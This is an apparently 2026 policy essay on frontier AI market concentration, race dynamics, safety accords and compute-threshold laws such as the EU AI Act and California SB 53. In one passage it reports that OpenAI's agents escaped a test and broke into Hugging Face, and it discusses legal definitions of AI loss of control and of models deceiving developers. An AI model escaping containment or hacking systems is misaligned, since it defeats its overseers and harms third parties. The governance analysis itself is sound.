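The best Chinese models are only months behind the frontier, but their developers' revenue makes the gap look larger. Low prices are part of the reason. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) finds that Chinese laboratories, with some exceptions, have offered their flagship products at a steep discount to American rivals. A developer that charges a fifth as much as its competitor needs five times as much use to earn the same revenue. Fortune found that the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, were all Chinese at one point in July 2026. These developers can easily compare prices, so they probably favour cheap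 models more than most business customers do. Epoch AI also lists indirect income from cloud services and advertising among the Chinese firms' revenue streams, and how much of that counts as AI revenue is a matter of judgement.

Ranking companies by users gives yet another order. OpenAI has around a billion users. Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, has about 117 million a month, and Anthropic has roughly one-twentieth as many as OpenAI, or perhaps 50 million. SpaceXAI therefore has more users than Anthropic but far less revenue. Only 1.9 million people pay for a Grok subscription, while Anthropic's business customers can each spend very large sums. User shares are most useful for judging how many people one company's model could mislead or persuade, but they are a poor guide to which companies can fund a training run.

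### What each measure leaves out

Models that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's strongest one in November 2026, have no sales. Korinek and Vipra argue that such models still affect competition, because a company with better internal tools will develop its next model faster. A company could extend its technical lead this way without gaining market share.

Market data also omits laboratories without a product. The start-up SSI had nothing on sale when it raised $2 billion in 2025. A military or intelligence project might never sell anything. Saudi Aramco has trained a large model, but its income comes from oil. All of these organizations and projects need chips and electricity, so an inventory of large computing sites might include them.

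Revenue shares can also miss the use of free open-weight models. The developer earns nothing when a company runs one on its own machines, and if the company pays a hosting platform, the money may never reach the developer. DeepSeek's revenue had reached $70 million as of July 2026 and MiniMax's annualised revenue was $800 million in August, according to The Information. MiniMax was a much larger business, but that doesn't mean it was correspondingly better at building models. Semafor's *Chinese AI companies aim to serve businesses* reports that Chinese open-weight models have spread around the world while their makers struggle to make a profit.

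Compute data don't show how companies reach and keep customers. In 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra accounted for 37 percent of that year's known training compute. Yet Google had 7 percent of generative AI sales at the end of the year, compared with 39 percent for OpenAI and 30 percent for Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI had a famous chatbot, and Microsoft already had its software in most offices. Google had announced Gemini only that December, so its sales could not yet reflect the model.

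Those 2023 figures also depend on whether we credit a sale to the company that sold the model or the one that developed it. OpenAI and Microsoft contribute about 2,400 points to the HHI if we count them as separate sellers, and about 4,800 if we credit both companies' sales to OpenAI as the developer.

Customers may also find it hard to switch providers. Korinek and Vipra point out that a flat subscription fee discourages people from paying for a second chatbot, and common technical standards would make it easier for businesses to change models. Google and Microsoft have both built AI into office software that people already use. A rival with equally good compute and models would still have to persuade those people to switch.

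### Will economies of scale leave only a few suppliers?

Korinek and Vipra set out the main economic argument for expecting concentration. Training a model is a large fixed cost, and serving each additional customer costs much less, so the average cost falls as sales grow. One model can also write code, plan holidays and answer health questions, which spreads the fixed cost over many industries.

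A simple calculation shows how rising fixed costs could reduce the number of suppliers. Let *R* be what all customers together pay in a year, minus the cost of serving them, and let *F* be what each developer must spend a year to stay at the frontier. If *n* equal developers share the market, each receives *R*/*n* and needs at least *F* to cover its costs. Therefore

*n* ≤ *R*/*F*

If *R* is $60 billion and *F* is $15 billion, the market can support four developers. If *F* then triples while *R* doubles, it can support two. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, meaning a market in which a single supplier has the lowest costs. They add that the market is also growing, and that it is unclear whether the market or *F* will grow faster.

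The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fourfold in 2025, while their compute spending has been growing three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that *R*/*F* has not collapsed so far, but it is only a rough test, because compute spending includes the cost of serving customers and revenue isn't profit.

Some forces that helped a few internet platforms dominate are weaker in AI. People join a social network because others are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. User data can improve a model, though Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of quality. They also cite work by Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit if the returns to extra data diminish quickly enough.

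Their view became less certain as competitors arrived. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. A later version, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), still said that the market for the most capable models "will have a tendency towards concentration". By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The revised paper, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, says only that economies of scale "may" create such a tendency.

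Competition on price was fierce in late 2024. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Sellers can't recover the cost of training at such prices, so a price war may lead to concentration. In several internet markets, companies lost money for years before most gave up and the survivors raised prices.

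Anthropic's 2026 results don't look like Bertrand competition. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third. One explanation is that its models are better than the alternatives for some work. Another is a shortage of chips. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30 percent that year. A developer with no spare chips gains little by undercutting a rival, because it can't serve the customers it would win. If scarcity explains the margins, they could shrink once the new data centres open.

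Companies have found it much easier to approach the leaders in capability than in revenue. About eight developers are within a year of the leaders, yet OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the money. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* counts only start-ups, so its figure excludes Google and Microsoft. The consultancy Exponential View estimated that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, as You and Bye report, which gives the two companies a little over half. Customer inertia also seems to vary. OpenAI has kept its huge lead in users, but Anthropic has overtaken it in revenue, mainly by selling to businesses. A few companies collect most of the revenue, as the scale argument implies, but so far more companies have been able to build a good model than it implies.

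### Matching the measure to the question

Revenue shares are the best starting point for assessing harm to customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the HHI would rise by 2*ab*, where *a* and *b* are their percentage shares. With August's revenue and a market of $200 billion, their shares are about 20 and 33 percent, so the index would rise by about 1,300 points to at least 2,750, well above both limits in the US merger guidelines. With their shares of the world's compute at the end of 2025, 11 and 7 percent, it would rise by about 150 points and probably stay far below the guidelines' limit of 1,800. Only the revenue figures would create a presumption against the merger. An investigation would also need evidence on prices and switching, and narrower markets, since a video generator can't replace a coding assistant.

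Different buyers need different figures to measure their dependence on suppliers. A business that builds its products on one company's model needs to know how many substitutes it has and what switching would cost, while a developer that rents its chips needs to know who owns them. At the agreed rate, Anthropic's rent to SpaceX equals 38 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, since the rent is several times what SpaceX's AI unit was earning before the deal.

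Sales are weak evidence of who may first build a dangerous capability, because a developer will probably have the first such model before it sells access to it. Tests of internal models are the most direct evidence, and R&D compute gives some idea of who could advance fastest over the next year. Revenue is more useful for forecasts several years ahead, because today's sales help pay for future data centres.

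An agreement to limit dangerous systems has to include every developer that could build one, because even a developer with 1 percent of the market, or none, could defeat its purpose. Negotiators would therefore need to know about each developer's capability and access to large amounts of compute, including compute held by governments. Revenue would help them estimate how much income each developer might give up by accepting a limit.

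## What does the number of frontier developers imply for racing and safety?

Agreements to limit dangerous systems should be easier to reach when few developers have to join. A small field might also race less, although two closely matched companies can race as hard as ten. But each developer that drops out leaves the others with more power.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which *n* teams compete to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

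The payoffs to each team are:

- 1 if its own project wins and succeeds;
- 1 − *e* if another team's project succeeds;
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other setting, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

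Suppose there are two teams, *e* and μ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both have chosen the same *s*, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. A win is worth *s* more than a loss, so the team gains *s*ε on average. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/2 on average. The team therefore benefits from lowering its safety when *s* is above one half and from raising it when *s* is below one half.

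Both teams end up at *s* = ½, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Each can expect a payoff of 0.25, although both would get 0.5 if they could trust each other to take full precautions. For any number of teams without information, the same reasoning gives

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or full safety if that fraction is above 1.

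### More teams, more hostility, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | μ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
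| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but the last two rows show an exception. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

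Teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Whether it is worse to know only one's own capability or everyone's depends on the other settings. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent if all capabilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own. With enmity at its maximum and μ at 2, public knowledge is worse, at 42 percent against 33.

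In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to an accurate description of real teams, which knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The description is much less accurate now that companies can test each other's released models within hours. The last two columns are the relevant ones for 2026, and they don't settle whether publishing more would help.

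### The size of the lead

When capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to make it pointless for the second team to overtake. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To win, the second team has to set its safety below the leader's by more than Δ. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win by dropping its own to just under 0.3, which would give it a payoff of about 0.3. If it accepts defeat it gets 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to gamble.

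The number of teams doesn't appear in this formula. Two equal rivals have a lead of zero and take no precautions. One leader with five followers, the nearest 0.3 behind, has a 40 percent chance of disaster at the same enmity, so this field of six is much safer than the field of two. Adding teams is dangerous on average only because it tends to bring the top two closer together. With μ at 1, the average lead is 0.33 for two teams and 0.14 for six.

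Measures of concentration can be misleading about how close a race is. A market with two equal firms has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 5,000. A market where one firm has half and five rivals have a tenth each has an index of 3,000, so it looks more competitive. Yet its largest firm may have a comfortable lead, while neither of the two equal firms has any lead.

### What compute data could supply

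Compute data can help estimate the number of teams and, less reliably, the leader's lead. One way to convert a difference in compute into a lead is to calculate how long the smaller developer would take to reach the leader's current level. If both developers' effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a developer with 1/*r* of the leader's compute is ln *r* / ln 30 years behind.

Compute data for the end of 2025 would have correctly shown that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were close, but not which was ahead. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had 10 percent more compute, which is a lead of about ten days. Given the uncertainty in DeepMind's figure alone, the lead could be anywhere from two months for OpenAI to six weeks for DeepMind. At that time, Google's best model was two points ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a lead of very roughly two months.

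The method fails badly for Meta. Its compute implied that it was two months behind OpenAI, but its best model was 21 points behind the leader, or more than a year and a half at the 2025 pace of progress. Meta then nearly caught up in four months, so an analyst using capability scores would have missed how soon it could return.

Neither kind of data shows how much capability a developer gives up by taking safety precautions. The race model defines the loss from full precautions as one unit of capability. A one-month lead is therefore worth a sixth of a unit if full precautions would delay a real project by six months, but only 1/36 of a unit if they would delay it by three years. Enmity between developers is just as hard to observe, and chip counts don't measure it.

 

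Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much, including uneven enmity and uncertainty about capabilities. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on Epoch AI's index, and a lead of zero implies no precautions in the model. A month later Anthropic raised the record by five points, which implies nearly complete precautions. Anthropic's caution is unlikely to have changed that much in a month. The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

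### The case against having few developers

The race model treats any project's success as a good outcome, though less good for its rivals, and leaves out what the winner does afterward. Advanced AI might let a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need many people to cooperate. With fewer developers, one group is more likely to have capabilities that nobody else can match.

The race model can represent this worry. If winning brings more power over the losers, teams have more reason to fear a rival's victory, and enmity rises. Without information, the chance of disaster depends on the product of *e* and *n*. When μ is 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 and two teams with an enmity of 1 both face a 50 percent chance of disaster, so mergers that reduced five teams to two would not lower the risk if they raised enmity that much.

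Armstrong and colleagues would probably answer that a merger should reduce enmity, since they recommend joint projects and shared technology as well as fewer teams. That seems plausible for companies that join willingly, but less so for those left out. If all the American laboratories merged, they would stop racing each other, but Chinese laboratories might have more reason to fear the merged laboratory.

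The argument about single points of failure depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and all have the same number of users. The chance that at least one fails is 19 percent with two developers and 57 percent with eight. But with two developers, one failure affects half of all users, and there is a 1 percent chance that both fail and leave users with no alternative. With eight, one failure affects an eighth of users, and the chance that all fail is negligible.

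Eight frontier developers are better than two if the risk is an outage or a flaw that gives users bad advice. Two are better if a single system that escapes control could do irreversible damage, because the aim is then to minimize the chance of even one failure. People on the two sides of this debate often have different disasters in mind. The benefit of having eight shrinks if they share suppliers or copy each other's models, because their failures are then not independent.

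Supporters of a small field reply that governments can watch a few companies more closely than many. But a government will find it hard to discipline a company it depends on, and companies that can easily agree on safety may also find it easy to agree on prices. Outside audits and wider access to the best models would address part of the concern about power without adding developers. The audits would not help if the auditors depended on the companies for work.

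### The White House Accord

Events in 2026 offer a rough test of the claim that coordination is easier among fewer developers. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The first five are the American developers with the most compute, or their parent companies, and Nvidia sells chips to most of them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of checks on each company, including outside assessments and supervision by an independent board. Trump called the pact "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

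On December 3, nine weeks after the signing, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls nonbinding. The companies are to hire external auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

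Getting every leading American developer to sign a one-page agreement is some evidence for the claim, since it would have been harder with sixty companies. But all six are American and were meeting with their own president, so that pressure may have mattered more than their number. They also gave up little by signing, because hiring an auditor is a much smaller burden than delaying a model. Basu summarizes the terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. The small number of developers has not yet led to an agreement under which a company gives up part of its lead.

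The accord also covers fewer developers than it seems to. Three developers lead, and about eight more are within a year of them. Five of those eleven have signed, directly or through a parent company. Amazon and the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have not. A list of the largest American holders of compute is a good guide to whom the White House invited, but it leaves out over half of the developers near the frontier.

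### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signers on November 9, when the statement was still open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese start-up Sakana AI.

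Only OpenAI and Anthropic are on both the Paris lists and the White House Accord. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. SpaceX and Nvidia are not on either list. The two frontier developers that signed had just under half of the five American leaders' compute at the end of 2025, according to the estimates.

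The text is in some ways more demanding than the accord. Developers commit to being able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation where appropriate. The Dutch version adds verification to the priorities in the Canadian one. But the text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

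The larger and more varied group agreed on at least as much as the smaller one, whereas it should have agreed on less if numbers were the main obstacle. However, several of the companies that mattered most did not take part, and some that did, such as the video company Synthesia, gave up very little by making a promise about frontier models. Who took part and what they stood to lose seem to explain these two agreements better than the number of companies does.

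### Proposals for common limits

A limit on capability would be a harder test, because companies would have to slow down. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories each adopt "common limits" based on perplexity, an equivalent way of expressing pretraining loss, and other measurements. In Kaplan's summary, a laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

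On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the same idea in an essay. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

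At the recent pace of improvement, such limits would matter soon. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.15 below the current level would have taken nearly seven years to reach at the old rate, but would take less than a year at the new one.

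Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in capping it. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap would encourage laboratories to compete through that stage instead. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also responded that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, and that laboratories could spend a pause finding better ways to train and be ready to move very fast once the limit was lifted.

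Compute would be a worse basis for such a limit in at least one respect, because a cap on FLOP would miss gains from using compute more efficiently. A cap on loss would catch those gains in pretraining. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, which Pachocki thought was worth accepting for shared safety measures. In the race model, such openness can increase the danger between hostile rivals and reduce it between friendlier ones. Companies also can't check that a rival is respecting a limit without knowing something about its models, so any agreement requires them to give up some secrecy.

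A limit would also change the leads. If the leaders stopped at a fixed level and a follower three months behind did not, the follower would catch up in about three months. In the race model, developers are least cautious when rivals are equally advanced, so a limit that later collapsed could leave a more dangerous race than before. To avoid this, followers would have to accept the limit too, including the Chinese developers that signed neither the accord nor the Paris Call. So far, only OpenAI and Anthropic are in discussions. They have exchanged loss curves, measured on different data, but have not agreed on a limit.

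## Which laws and agreements can rest on compute counts?

The leading companies have not agreed on a common limit, but several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. Lawmakers chose these numbers when the largest training runs were much smaller and the link between compute and capability was stronger.

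### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including safety testing and reports of serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

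California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the original run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

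The revenue test determines how much a company has to do. According to a California State Assembly analysis, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that meet the compute threshold but not the revenue test must produce a high-level transparency report. The law doesn't set a safety standard for either group.

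New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader definition. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that the act first covered distilled models and set a minimum compute cost of $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, use the same definition.

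The laws also count operations differently. The AI Act's recitals include the generation of synthetic data in the total, but California's definition doesn't mention it. If a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to generate synthetic data and 7 × 10^25 to train a model on it, the total under the AI Act is 1.1 × 10^26. The total under California's law might be only 7 × 10^25, which is below that law's threshold.

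### Who is covered?

The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the 12 developers known to have passed it by mid-2025 are a starting point for identifying who is subject to the rules for models above it. Other companies have probably passed it since. The Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, so it does not cover unreleased models and may not cover Saudi Aramco's Metabrain.

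It is harder to tell from outside which developers California's law covers. xAI is the only developer with a model publicly estimated to be clearly above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has said that "most" of its 2026 models were below that amount, which suggests that some were above it. The state also seems to treat OpenAI as covered. In September 2026, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) referred to recent incidents "from large frontier developers", and OpenAI's systems had caused the best known of them.

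The law can cover a developer without covering all of its models. If Anthropic has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, it must publish a framework, but it does not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model trained with less compute than that, however capable the model is.

The revenue test exempts some capable companies from the stricter duties. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so it would not have counted as large in 2026 even if it had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The start-up SSI, which had no product when it raised $2 billion, would also have been exempt. Amazon and Alibaba easily pass the revenue test, but no public estimate shows that either has passed the compute threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) anticipated part of this problem, stating in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous enough to need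 further legislation.

### A first filter or a boundary?

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds as a first filter mainly on practical grounds, since compute can be known before there is a model to test. They want regulators to base any safety requirements on a closer look at the models above the threshold, not on the threshold itself.

The EU can exempt models above its compute threshold and apply its rule to models below it. California's law places no requirements on a developer whose models are all below its threshold, so a badly placed threshold does more harm there than in the EU.

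Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, objected to the whole approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A threshold could therefore burden harmless models while missing dangerous ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is recent evidence for the second concern, since it roughly matched Grok 4 but was probably below even the EU's threshold.

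The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, sees no strong technical basis for either number. It notes that the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, before any model on the market had used that much compute. It also worries about the burden of covering too many models, since forecasts put hundreds above 10^26 by 2030. The case for a first filter survives these objections, because flagging some harmless models is acceptable as long as the closer look takes little effort. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, so the filter should be set fairly low.

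How long a fixed threshold remains useful depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's clear scope but warns that efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, if a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with ten times the threshold, developers could build an equally capable model below the threshold after about four and a half years. At the sixfold annual gain estimated from frontier models, it would take 15 months. California's annual review might keep up with either rate if the legislature acts on it.

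### California's two reviews

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says a California review found that the threshold had left serious incidents out of scope. He probably means *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's recommendations without mentioning a new compute threshold. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. If "all AI companies" is meant literally, training compute would no longer determine who must meet the baseline standards.

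The most prominent incident outside the scope of SB 53, California's first AI safety law, came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

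One possible reason is that the experimental models involved may have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Another is how SB 53 defines an incident. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Hacking a company without hurting anyone could easily fall outside both categories, however much compute was used to train the model.

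The executive order that commissioned the review fits the second explanation better. It called for the definition of reportable incidents to include more kinds of loss of control, and it did not mention training compute. Lowering the compute threshold alone might therefore not have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, and Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report.

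SB 53 also requires a separate annual review of its definitions, and this review deals directly with compute. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Its first recommendations to the legislature are due by January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of agency reports, shows no filing so far.

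Compute does well on the first two criteria but now does badly on the third, because companies disclose so little. A capability test would be easier to check from outside once a model is available, but it can't give a firm answer before training. The department must align its definitions with any federal law as far as the purpose of SB 53 allows. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act with its current definition, that would be a reason to keep the 10^26 threshold.

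### Whom would other rules add or drop?

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the law should cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which would include many of Anthropic's own recent models. If the revenue test stayed at $500 million, the change would also add large companies that have trained only modest models by current standards, such as Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and possibly Saudi Aramco. Z.ai would stay outside the stricter tier until its revenue grew, and Kimi K2.5 would still be below the compute threshold. The proposal would close most of the gap in coverage for the richest developers, but less of it for followers that train with less compute.

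The table shows how several rules would apply to 11 developers. The last column uses an invented threshold of 500,000 H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Within a year of the leaders | Above 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | not known | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | yes | not known | yes | yes |
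| Anthropic | yes | probably | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | not known | yes | yes |
| SpaceXAI | yes | yes | probably | yes |
| Z.ai | yes | not known | yes | unlikely |
| Moonshot | not known | not known | yes | unlikely |
| DeepSeek | not known | not known | yes | unlikely |
| Alibaba | not known | not known | yes | not known |
| Amazon | not known | not known | yes | not known |
| Mistral AI | yes | not known | no | unlikely |

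Outsiders know least about the 10^26 threshold, which is the one that three American states use.

A frontier-relative threshold, set as a fraction of the largest training run's compute, would keep the number of covered models manageable. Going by Epoch AI's 2025 list, a threshold at a tenth of Grok 4's compute, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would cover the five developers at the top of the table and drop Z.ai and Mistral. But because the largest run may be secret, a regulator would have to collect the compute figures and announce the threshold in advance.

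It is also poorly suited to a danger that appears at a fixed level of capability. Suppose an ability first appears in the largest run, the threshold is a tenth of that run, and the largest run grows fivefold a year. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the compute needed for the ability falls below the threshold after

ln 10 / ln (5 × 6) = 0.68 years,

or about eight months, compared with 15 months for a fixed threshold that starts at the same level. A developer could leave the rule's scope simply by being eight months behind, even though its model would be as dangerous as the one that had worried the regulator.

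Capability tests, unlike compute counts, would include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon, and exclude Mistral and Aramco. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question. The AI Act already takes a similar approach, defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

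The choice of test would then determine who is covered. Kimi K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than its general scores suggest, so a rule based on cyberattack ability might exempt it, while one based on general ability would not. If the law covered only released models, a developer could also avoid coverage by keeping its strongest model for internal use. A law based on capability tests therefore needs to provide access to internal models or include another rule that applies earlier.

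**Rules for developers** avoid some of these problems by covering a company based on its total resources. A company would be covered even if each of its models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and it would know this before starting a particular run. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several such tests, including more than $500 million a year in AI research and development spending, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also has a separate capability requirement.

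OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D in 2025, far above the threshold in the spending test. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the period Denain and Wu studied and may have been below $500 million even with staff included. The $1 billion capital test would cover SSI, which California's revenue test misses. But a spending rule exempts companies that follow the leaders at lower cost, and a company with many other businesses may have some freedom to decide which costs count as AI research.

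A rule based on total compute has a similar effect. A threshold of 3 percent of the world's AI compute would have been 480,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it would have covered all five leading American developers. The estimated world total of 16 million is uncertain, but the same five would be covered if it were 12 million, since the threshold would then fall to 360,000. A percentage threshold also rises as the supply of chips grows. The rule would have to count rented chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic own few, and combine affiliates' compute, as SB 53 does with revenue.

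*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, was sceptical of general rules based on a developer's size and favoured combining compute with other measures. It was written when training compute was a better guide to capability than it is now, and its advice to combine measures holds up better than its doubts about developer-level rules. A law could cover every developer above a certain total of R&D compute and add any other developer whose model passed a capability test. Followers such as Moonshot would then be covered later than the leaders, once one of their models passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

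### Publishing how companies use their compute

Any rule based on R&D compute needs figures that companies don't regularly publish. Anthropic's September 2026 snapshot of its own compute allocation can't show whether that allocation is changing.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a regular version. Each company would record how many chip-hours every job uses, convert them to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into categories. The company might publish the result every two weeks. Their example of a company that is not holding back research looks like this:

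| Use of compute | Share of the company's compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers, with no later use in training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results later used in training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| R&D with little effect on capabilities | 4% |

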